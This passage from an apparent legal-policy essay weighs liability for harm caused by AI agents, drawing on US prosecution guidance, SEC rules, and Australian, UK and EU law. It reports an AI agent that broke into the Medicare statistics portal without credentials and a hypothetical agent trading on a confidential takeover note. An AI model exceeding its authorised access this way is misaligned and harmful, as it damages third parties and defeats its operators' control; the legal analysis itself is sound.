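Suppose an investment firm lets an AI agent buy up to $1 million of shares overnight without approval. The agent can also search the firm's files. One night it finds a confidential note about a client's plan to take over a small company, and it buys 50,000 of that company's shares at $20 each. The next day the client announces the takeover, the price rises to $26, and the firm has made $300,000.

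A trader who deliberately used the note in this way would have committed insider trading. The agent cannot commit a crime, so prosecutors would look for a person at the firm who had the required mental state.

| Evidence | Points towards charges | Points away from charges |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A manager told the agent to use confidential files to find profitable trades | The firm told the agent to use only public information and blocked the folders it knew were sensitive |
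| Access to the note | A manager opened the client files to the agent to raise its returns | An employee saved the note in the wrong folder |
| Earlier tests | The agent made similar trades in tests, and a manager kept using it because they were profitable | The firm tested for this problem and found nothing |
| Monitoring | A manager switched off an alert to avoid learning about such trades | An alert worked, and staff stopped the agent that morning |
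| Records | Staff deleted the logs when investigators called | The firm could show each instruction and step |
| Response | The firm hid the trade and kept the profit | The firm reported the trade and gave up the profit |

The instructions and earlier tests are likely to be the most important evidence because they can show what a manager wanted or knew before 2 a.m. If the manager had no criminal intent when the agent made the trade, hiding it afterwards doesn't change that, although a jury might infer from the concealment that the manager had wanted such trades all along. Deleting records to obstruct a federal investigation is a separate crime, and it may be easier to prove than insider trading.

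A harder case would be a firm whose staff had received three alerts about similar trades in the previous month but had not opened them. The firm's monitoring was clearly poor, but if the staff missed the alerts only because they were overworked, they were probably careless rather than wilfully blind. A prosecutor could criticise the programme but might be unable to charge anyone.

If the manager had ordered the trade, the firm could also be guilty, even if its written policy prohibited insider trading. Its compliance programme would then affect how the department responded. If the firm had reported the trade promptly and kept good records, prosecutors might charge only the manager.

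### Guidance that creates no duties

According to its cover page, the memorandum creates no new legal obligations and does not require any particular technology, test or way of keeping records. A company cannot break the law merely by ignoring the memorandum. But a lawyer advising a company on AI now knows many of the questions prosecutors will ask, and would be wise to have the client prepare answers.

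Woodward presents this as a benefit to companies, since the guidance makes the department's decisions more predictable. It also lets each company choose controls that suit its work. But a company may not learn what prosecutors consider "reasonable" until they are investigating it. The task force can revise the memorandum at any time, and because nothing in it is binding, companies have little opportunity to challenge it in court.

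The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary document from September 2026, raises a similar problem. It calls for companies to keep rigorous internal controls so that their AI works as planned, and to detect and fix problems quickly. The memorandum describes the Accord as informative, so prosecutors might use it as a guide to good practice, perhaps even when judging a company that never agreed to it. A company that publicly promised to follow the Accord faces a further risk, because a false promise to consumers about safety could be deceptive under the FTC Act even if the promise was voluntary.

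The guidance's effect on companies' behaviour will depend on how likely they think an investigation is. Suppose a logging system costs $200,000 a year, and good records would save a company $10 million in penalties if prosecutors investigated it. The system pays for itself only if the chance of an investigation is at least 2% a year. A company that puts the chance at 1% has no financial reason to buy it, unless the records are useful for something else.

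Staff losses at the department may lower that chance. Richer (2026) reports in *Blanche seeks to rally a depleted Justice Department workforce in first speech* that firings and resignations had depleted the workforce by August 2026. AI cases are likely to need both experienced prosecutors and technical experts, and it is unclear how much the losses affected the teams that would handle them.

Prosecutors may also apply the guidance selectively. The day after its release, the former federal prosecutor Andrew Weissmann wrote that the department was plainly not applying it to the chip company Nvidia, and suggested that this was because of the company's friendship with the president. He criticised Blanche for saying he had no reason to think Nvidia was anything but a "good corporate citizen", when the company had never had a chief compliance officer. One day is too short to judge how prosecutors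 are using new guidance, and the memorandum tells them how to assess a company they are investigating, not which companies to investigate. But Weissmann does identify a weakness of relying on prosecutors, who have wide freedom not to pursue a company.

### What a binding rule would add

Financial law already includes the kind of binding rule that the memorandum avoids. The Investment Advisers Act requires advisers to have and enforce written policies to prevent the misuse of confidential information. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can penalise a firm for weak policies without proving that anyone traded illegally. In 2020 it fined Ares Management $1 million under this requirement without accusing the firm of insider trading.

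If the investment firm in the example were subject to the rule, the three unopened alerts could be enough for a civil penalty. The SEC would not have to find a guilty manager. It could also have examined the firm's policies before the agent made its first trade, whereas the Justice Department normally becomes involved only when it suspects a crime.

Another SEC rule requires brokers with direct access to the stock market to have controls that stop erroneous orders. In August 2012, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes, and the company lost over $460 million. Before the market opened that day, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but nobody acted on them. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for inadequate controls. Under the Justice Department's approach, the emails would be evidence of a poor compliance programme,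 but they would not lead to a charge without proof of a crime.

Knight's case also shows the limits of regulating in advance, because the SEC's rule for brokers was already in force when the software failed and did not prevent the loss. Rules also impose costs on careful companies, and a regulator may require the wrong controls, especially for a technology that changes quickly. The SEC had decades of experience with stock trading when it wrote its rule, but no agency has comparable experience with AI agents that can negotiate contracts, write software and send emails.

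Both SEC rules apply to human traders and ordinary software as well as AI, so a supporter of Blanche's position could cite them as evidence that existing law already covers the riskiest uses. But the rules exist because regulators and legislators wrote duties for finance. No equivalent rule covers an agent that tests its hacking skills at an AI company, and prosecutors cannot create one.

### Whom to prosecute, and when

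Blanche opposes "regulation by prosecution". The danger is real, because prosecutors could use a criminal case to set a standard that no legislature has approved. Corporate cases rarely reach trial, so a company might accept new safety terms to avoid the risk of conviction, and its competitors might then adopt the same terms. As with the FTC's order against Rytr, no judge would have tested the legal theory. A company should be able to know what the criminal law requires before it acts.

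The objection that prosecution regulates AI is much weaker when a company has broken a clear law. Charging managers who told an AI agent to trade on confidential information would not regulate AI, because insider trading was already illegal. The objection is strongest when prosecutors accuse a company of careless testing and Congress has not said how careful developers must be.

Kash Patel, the FBI's director, would limit scrutiny to models built for crime. This would make intent easier to prove, since a developer who designs and sells a chatbot for writing scam emails can hardly claim not to have expected scams. It would also protect developers of general-purpose models from suspicion just because some of their customers are criminals. But it would leave out nearly all the systems in the best-known American cases. Steve Kramer's acquaintance cloned Biden's voice with a commercial service,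 and both ChatGPT and Grok have many lawful uses. The FBI could also miss a company that learned its ordinary product was helping criminals and chose not to stop it.

Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, takes nearly the opposite view. In 2026 she argued for charging AI companies and executives now, consistent with her position in office in 2023 that AI has no exemption from existing law. The department's own policy partly supports her argument. In a May 2025 memorandum, the department made prosecuting individuals, including executives, its "first priority", but added that not all corporate misconduct warrants charging the company. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) reports that Blanche, then deputy attorney general, repeated these themes that December.

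The case for acting now is stronger for investigations than for charges. Prosecutors can use a grand jury to demand documents and testimony before they have enough evidence to convict anyone. In the Hugging Face case, they could establish what OpenAI's managers knew when they restarted the tests. If the records showed only poor judgment, a charge would probably fail, and a public acquittal could make later cases harder to bring.

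The 26 attorneys general who wrote to Congress on 24 September want it to create a framework. State enforcers have been among the most active users of existing law against AI companies, so their request deserves some weight, though it does not prove that existing law has failed. A framework could set safety duties and give someone the power to enforce them, but it could also replace stricter state laws with a weaker national standard. Unlike Blanche's guidance, a statute would bind companies whether or not prosecutors suspected a crime, and a later attorney general could not withdraw it.

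## Australia, the United Kingdom and the European Union: is existing law enough?

In December 2025 Australia's government took a position close to Todd Blanche's, that general law already covers most AI harms. Eleven months later it was planning an AI safety regulator, mandatory duties for AI companies and possibly a new crime. Britain has relied on its existing regulators since 2023. The European Union has an AI Act and has also rewritten its general law on defective products to cover software.

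### Australia's guardrails and the National AI Plan

Australia at first leaned towards AI-specific law. In September 2024 the industry department proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI. Developers and deployers would have had to make someone accountable for compliance, manage risks, check their data, test systems before and after release, and ensure that a human could intervene. They would also have had to tell people when AI was involved, let them challenge the outcome, share information with other companies in the supply chain, keep records, and pass an assessment of their compliance.

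The department treated any use of AI as high-risk if it had serious foreseeable effects on people's rights, health, safety or legal position, such as screening job applicants. It also treated the most capable general-purpose models as high-risk, whatever their use, because nobody can foresee everything people will do with them. It left open whether to impose the guardrails through one new AI act or by amending existing laws one at a time.

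In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing the planned AI guardrails until officials had finished looking for gaps in existing law. It saw AI-specific rules as a last resort. That December, the Australian Government's *National AI Plan* (2025) left the guardrails out.

*Keep Australians safe*, the chapter on risk in the Australian Government's plan, explains why the government chose to rely on existing laws. These laws are "largely technology-neutral", so they can apply to AI without mentioning it. Regulators already know their industries, and the government thought it could respond faster by fixing particular laws than by building a new system. It also wanted to give businesses legal certainty. A new AI Safety Institute would test models and advise regulators, and regulators would report any gaps they found. The government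 promised to intervene if these arrangements proved inadequate.

### What the Australian reviews found

The government could cite several official reviews. The Treasury had concluded that consumers have the same protections when they buy AI products as when they buy anything else. The consumer regulator was already enforcing consumer law against AI products. In October 2025 it sued Microsoft, alleging that the company had misled about 2.7 million customers over their subscription options when it added its Copilot assistant and raised prices.

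The consumer law is less clear about injuries. Manufacturers are strictly liable for injuries from goods with a safety defect, and "goods" includes computer software. But a court might class a chatbot that people use through a website as a service. An injured customer would then generally have to show that the supplier had not used due care and skill. The plan described the review's suggestions as "minor opportunities to clarify existing rules" and promised to consult the states and territories about them.

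Privacy law had larger gaps. A review of Australia's Privacy Act 1988 produced 116 proposals, and Parliament enacted some of them in late 2024. People have been able to sue over serious invasions of privacy since June 2025. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Act must disclose in their privacy policies any use of personal information in automated decisions that significantly affect people. But the amendments kept an exemption for most businesses with a turnover of A$3 million or less. A small AI start-up may therefore have no duties under the Act, unless it provides health services or trades in personal data.

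Training an AI model normally involves copying text and images, and Australian copyright law has no general "fair use" defence like the American one. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that the Australian government refused to let OpenAI and Anthropic bypass copyright for training, so they would have to negotiate licences. The law's main weakness is that it governs copying in Australia, and a company can train its model elsewhere. The government has since said it wants to stop AI companies from training on Australian content without paying, which suggests it thinks the present law is not enough.

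The health review only partly supports relying on existing law. *Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025), published by the TGA, the medicines and medical devices regulator, found that most of the laws it examined would need only minor changes. But the regulator expected economy-wide safeguards, such as the proposed guardrails, to help where gaps remained, and the government dropped the guardrails five months later.

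Each of these reviews looked at an area that already had a statute and a responsible department, so none was a natural place to ask who supervises a company that loses control of its own software during a test. Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026), in *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, described the plan's safety content as little more than "a single dot point". They also noted that the government had scrapped its own proposal for an expert advisory body.

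In April 2026 the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) still promised to protect people by reviewing and adapting existing laws. FBC News' *'Just more bureaucracy'* (2026) reports that in July Prime Minister Anthony Albanese declared an end to the case-by-case approach and promised an AI office in his own department. His government learned only later that an OpenAI agent had broken into one of its websites. The breach therefore cannot explain the July decision, but it made the plans for new law much more urgent.

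### The Medicare portal breach

Services Australia runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and has an online portal for Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health research agency. It then found a way to make the Medicare portal's server carry out its instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information.

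OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. The team emailed a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September. Staff noticed the message the following afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived, and Albanese announced it on 24 September.

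The warning came nearly 12 weeks after the break-in. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, separates the 54 days OpenAI took to discover the breach from the month it then took to report it. A new legal duty to report within 72 hours of discovery would have brought the warning forward by nearly four weeks, but only better monitoring would have shortened the first 54 days. Reporting rules would also need to name a contact who reads messages promptly, since the email took nine days to reach the government's cyber security coordinator.

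Existing reporting duties did not fit the incident well. They mostly require organisations to report intrusions into their own systems, but in this case the company responsible for the intruding agent knew about the intrusion first. The Privacy Act's data breach rules cover personal information, and the agent apparently took none. Stone wants a legal duty to disclose such incidents because the AI company holds almost all the evidence. Stone also asked officials what the response had cost taxpayers, and nobody could provide a figure.

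### Which Australian laws might apply

Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). Two offences in the federal Criminal Code come closest:

- **Unauthorised access to restricted data**, which carries up to two years in prison. The prosecutor must prove that the defendant intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. The published statistics would not count as restricted, but the internal files might if an access control protected them.
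- **Unauthorised modification of data**, which carries up to ten years. The defendant must know that the modification is unauthorised and be reckless about whether it impairs the computer's security, reliability or operation. Creating a test file could count as a modification, though it may not have impaired anything.

Causation would be fairly easy to prove. Under the Code, a person causes unauthorised access if their conduct substantially contributes to it, and OpenAI's staff started the agent. The Code can also apply to overseas conduct that has results in Australia. The mental state would be hard to prove, as it is under American hacking law. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), calls AI agents "a poor fit for offences of this kind". *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, an article on similar incidents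 by the law firm Sparke Helmore, reaches the same conclusion and adds that evidence would be hard to collect across borders.

Australian law gives prosecutors an argument that American law does not. Under the Criminal Code, a court can attribute intention or knowledge to a company whose corporate culture encouraged, tolerated or led to the offence, or which failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. Prosecutors have seldom used this rule. In a case against OpenAI, they might cite a *New York Times* report, relayed by Stone, that the company ignored employees' warnings that it was not monitoring tests properly. But poor monitoring falls short of a culture that tolerates hacking, and no court has applied the rule to software that acted unexpectedly.

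The new privacy claim is little help either, because there is no sign that anyone's private information was exposed. Even if the agent had read medical records, a patient would have faced much the same problem of proof, because the claim requires an intentional or reckless invasion of privacy.

OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the incident, according to a *Guardian* report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). A reporter asked Albanese whether this was because the company had not technically broken the law, and he did not answer directly. Without a prosecution, no court will decide how the Code applies to AI agents.

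### What Australia has enacted and what it has promised

On 10 November the government released 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the breach, but not the review itself, and said it had accepted them all. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that ministers also promised a regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on AI companies. The announcements sound firmer than the recommendations, some of which are only that officials consider an idea. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations create no duty to report incidents and set no start date for one.

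| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Computer offences in the Criminal Code | In force, but with the difficulties over mental state |
| Crime of sharing sexual deepfakes without consent | In force since September 2024 |
| Right to sue over serious invasions of privacy | In force since June 2025 |
| Disclosure of automated decisions in privacy policies | Enacted; starts on 10 December 2026 |
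| AI Safety Institute | Operating, with an advisory role |
| AI safety regulator and mandatory safety duties | Announced; the government plans to introduce a bill in 2027 |
| Mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents | Part of the announced duties; the recommendation is to "consider" it |
| "Failure to prevent" offence | One option for officials to consider |

The duties under consideration would require AI companies to maintain security throughout development, manage serious risks, publish their safety frameworks, report incidents to the government quickly and allow independent evaluation of their models. Like the 2024 guardrails, they cover risk and testing, but they focus on the companies that build models, so a bank that uses AI to refuse loans might have had duties under the guardrails but have none under the new proposals.

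Another recommendation is to protect companies that report incidents and near misses, with rules similar to Australia's existing "limited use" rules. Those rules restrict what the government can do with information a company gives it during a cyber incident. This protection would encourage early reports, but could make it harder to use a company's own account as evidence against it. Investigators would then need separate powers to obtain the company's logs.

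The possible "failure to prevent" offence would deal directly with the problem of mental state. It would apply to a company responsible for developing an AI model that engaged in harmful conduct, if the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

Australia already has an offence of this type. Since September 2024, a company has been guilty if an associate bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. But the person who pays the bribe has a guilty mind, and the meaning of "bribe" is well understood. With an AI agent there may be no guilty person, so the offence would depend much more on how the law defines "harmful conduct". That term could cover both a chatbot's rude answer and an agent's attack on a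 hospital.

Courts would also have to decide which steps are reasonable. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales's AI Institute, argues that OpenAI could have prevented the hack by disconnecting the agent from the internet. Disconnection would work for a test of hacking skills, but an agent researching health spending needs some access to information. OpenAI might instead have given it copies of public documents or blocked it from sending commands to outside servers. Walsh also wants executives to be criminally liable, because he thinks no fine can be large enough to worry companies this rich.

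Foreign policy may limit how far Australia goes in regulating AI. The Trump administration has already objected to Australia's ban on social media for under-16s and its levies on platforms that carry news. Henry Fraser, one of the plan's critics, told Reuters that the government seemed to have decided that domestic concern about AI was reason to act anyway.

### Britain's five principles

The British government set out its approach in a March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It asked existing regulators to apply five principles within their own areas:

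- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision and get it put right

The government mainly argued that a system's risk depends on how people use it. A chatbot that handles returns for a clothing shop needs less supervision than similar software that helps diagnose patients, and the medicines regulator understands diagnosis better than a new AI regulator would. The government also feared that a statute would be out of date before it took effect and would burden small companies.

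The principles have no legal force of their own. The white paper suggested Parliament might later require regulators to have regard to them, but the government wanted to try a voluntary approach first. A regulator that thinks an AI system is unfair can act only if the system also breaks a law the regulator enforces.

This arrangement works best in heavily supervised industries such as banking and medicine. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, warned in 2023 that large parts of the economy had no regulator with a full view of how people used AI. In recruitment, for example, the equality regulator can act against discrimination and the data protection regulator against misuse of personal data, but no regulator is responsible for checking whether hiring software works. An applicant in Derek Mobley's position might have to approach two regulators and then pay for a lawsuit. A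 regulator's powers may also cover only part of a product, as when Ofcom could investigate images made with Grok on X but not those made with the standalone chatbot.

A developer of general-purpose models is even harder to assign to a regulator. Each regulator sees the effects in its own industry, but the developer may have made the decision that caused them during training, before anyone knew which industry would use the model. Britain's AI Security Institute examines such models by agreement with their developers and has no power to stop a release.

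Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the government's legislative programme, mentioned suitable legislation but did not name an AI bill, and the government had not introduced one by the end of 2025. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, reintroduced his bill to create an AI authority in March 2025, but private members' bills rarely become law without government support.

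### The Law Commission on causation, mental state and legal personality

In July 2025 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, published *AI and the Law*, a discussion paper that makes no proposals. It examines where AI might leave a "liability gap", meaning harm for which no person or company is legally responsible.

Causation is one possible gap in existing law. Suppose one company trains a model, another adapts it to read medical scans, and a hospital uses it without checking its results. If the model misses a patient's tumour, the patient may be unable to show whether the training, the adaptation or the hospital's reliance on the system caused the harm, especially if nobody can explain the model's answer. Each company can also argue that a later party's actions broke the chain of causation.

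Another problem is the mental state that the law requires. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, like Australia's Criminal Code, generally requires a hacker to know that the access is unauthorised. The problem extends beyond criminal law, because civil claims such as deceit also depend on what someone knew or did not care about.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a Singapore court judged what a trading firm had known by looking at the knowledge of the programmer who wrote its software. After a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange, the firm's program had sold tokens at about 250 times their market price. The exchange cancelled the trades, arguing that the contracts rested on a mistake. The court found that the programmer had not written the software to exploit such a fault, and the firm won. The court stressed that the program was deterministic, meaning that it would always give the same output for the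 same input. That reasoning works less well for an AI agent that chooses its own method, because its developers' knowledge beforehand reveals much less about what it will do.

The Law Commission also discusses making AI systems legal persons, as companies are, so that victims could sue the system itself. The system would need money or insurance to pay a judgment. Otherwise, a developer could avoid paying by putting a risky agent in a legal shell with no assets, an extreme form of Shavell's judgment-proof problem. The Commission calls the option radical and doubts that current systems are advanced enough to justify it.

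The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes a more practical approach to self-driving cars by requiring a company, usually the manufacturer or developer, to take responsibility for how an authorised vehicle drives itself. The person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for dangerous driving while the car is in control. A regulator can fine the company or suspend the vehicle's authorisation, and the company commits a crime if it withholds safety information or gives false safety information. The government has planned to implement the scheme fully in 2027. The Act is AI-specific, although the UK officially prefers to rely on existing law. Because the responsible company is named in advance, courts don't have to decide what the car "knew". This approach is easier to apply to cars, which already need approval before they can use the road, than to AI agents, which anyone can run on a rented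 server.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU has responded to the same difficulties by making civil claims easier to prove. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, even if they cause harm later. But a software update that substantially modifies an earlier product can bring it under the new rules.

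The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product whether the customer downloads it or uses it online, which settles a question that Australian consumer law leaves open. The only general exception is for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer is strictly liable for defects, and a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. In deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider its ability to keep learning after release. The manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that appears after sale if the software is still under its control and the defect arises from an update or from the lack of one needed for safety.

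Victims must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but courts can help them get evidence. Suppose an AI app sold in 2027 recommends 40 units of insulin instead of four after an update, and a user with diabetes ends up in hospital. If the user's evidence makes the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant test results and logs, with protection for trade secrets.

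The court must presume that the app was defective if the company withholds the evidence, if the app broke mandatory safety rules intended to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury in normal use. If the company discloses everything but the experts still can't explain the model's answer, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided that the technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the user shows that whatever is to be presumed is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance with logs showing that the user injected a different dose from the one recommended.

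These rules reduce the chance that a company escapes liability because victims lack evidence, but they do not solve the judgment-proof problem. They may also make some companies pay for harm they did not cause, if the evidence that would clear them is as hard to interpret as the evidence against them. Because the rules are in a directive, each member state has to write them into national law. If a country misses the deadline, victims there generally cannot rely on the directive itself when suing a private company.

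Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data that they do not use exclusively for work. Neither Hugging Face nor Services Australia could have used it against OpenAI. It would not compensate a rejected job applicant for lost wages or a defamed person for harm to their reputation.

It is also unclear whether the directive covers chatbot answers, because its introductory text states that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader suffered a severe skin reaction, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company could argue that dangerous advice is likewise information.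 The victim would answer that the defect lies in the software that composed the advice, much as Megan Garcia separated the design of Character.AI from the ideas in its conversations. European courts have not yet decided between these arguments.

### Why the AI Liability Directive failed

In September 2022, the European Commission had also proposed the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have covered claims by businesses as well as individuals, and losses that product liability leaves out, such as those from discrimination. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a relevant duty, and met certain other conditions, the court would have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output.

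The claimant would still have had to prove fault, so the proposal was less generous than strict liability. In the Hugging Face case, it might have helped a claimant connect a proven lapse in containment to what the agents did next, but the claimant would still have had to prove that OpenAI had been careless.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, and it did so later that year. Its official reason was "no foreseeable agreement" among member states and the European Parliament. Several governments doubted that the EU needed the measure on top of the AI Act and the new product rules, and technology companies had lobbied against it. The Commission was also trying to reduce the regulatory burden on business. Axel Voss, the member of Parliament responsible for the proposal, objected that companies would now face a patchwork of national rules, and accused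 the Commission of giving in to industry.

The doubts about duplication had some basis, since the revised product directive already helps people with physical injuries, whose claims are among the most serious. But the two proposals were meant to cover different losses. After the withdrawal, if an AI agent damaged a European company's servers, the company would have to rely on the fault rules of whichever national law applied. In many countries, it would itself have to prove how the developer's carelessness led to the attack.
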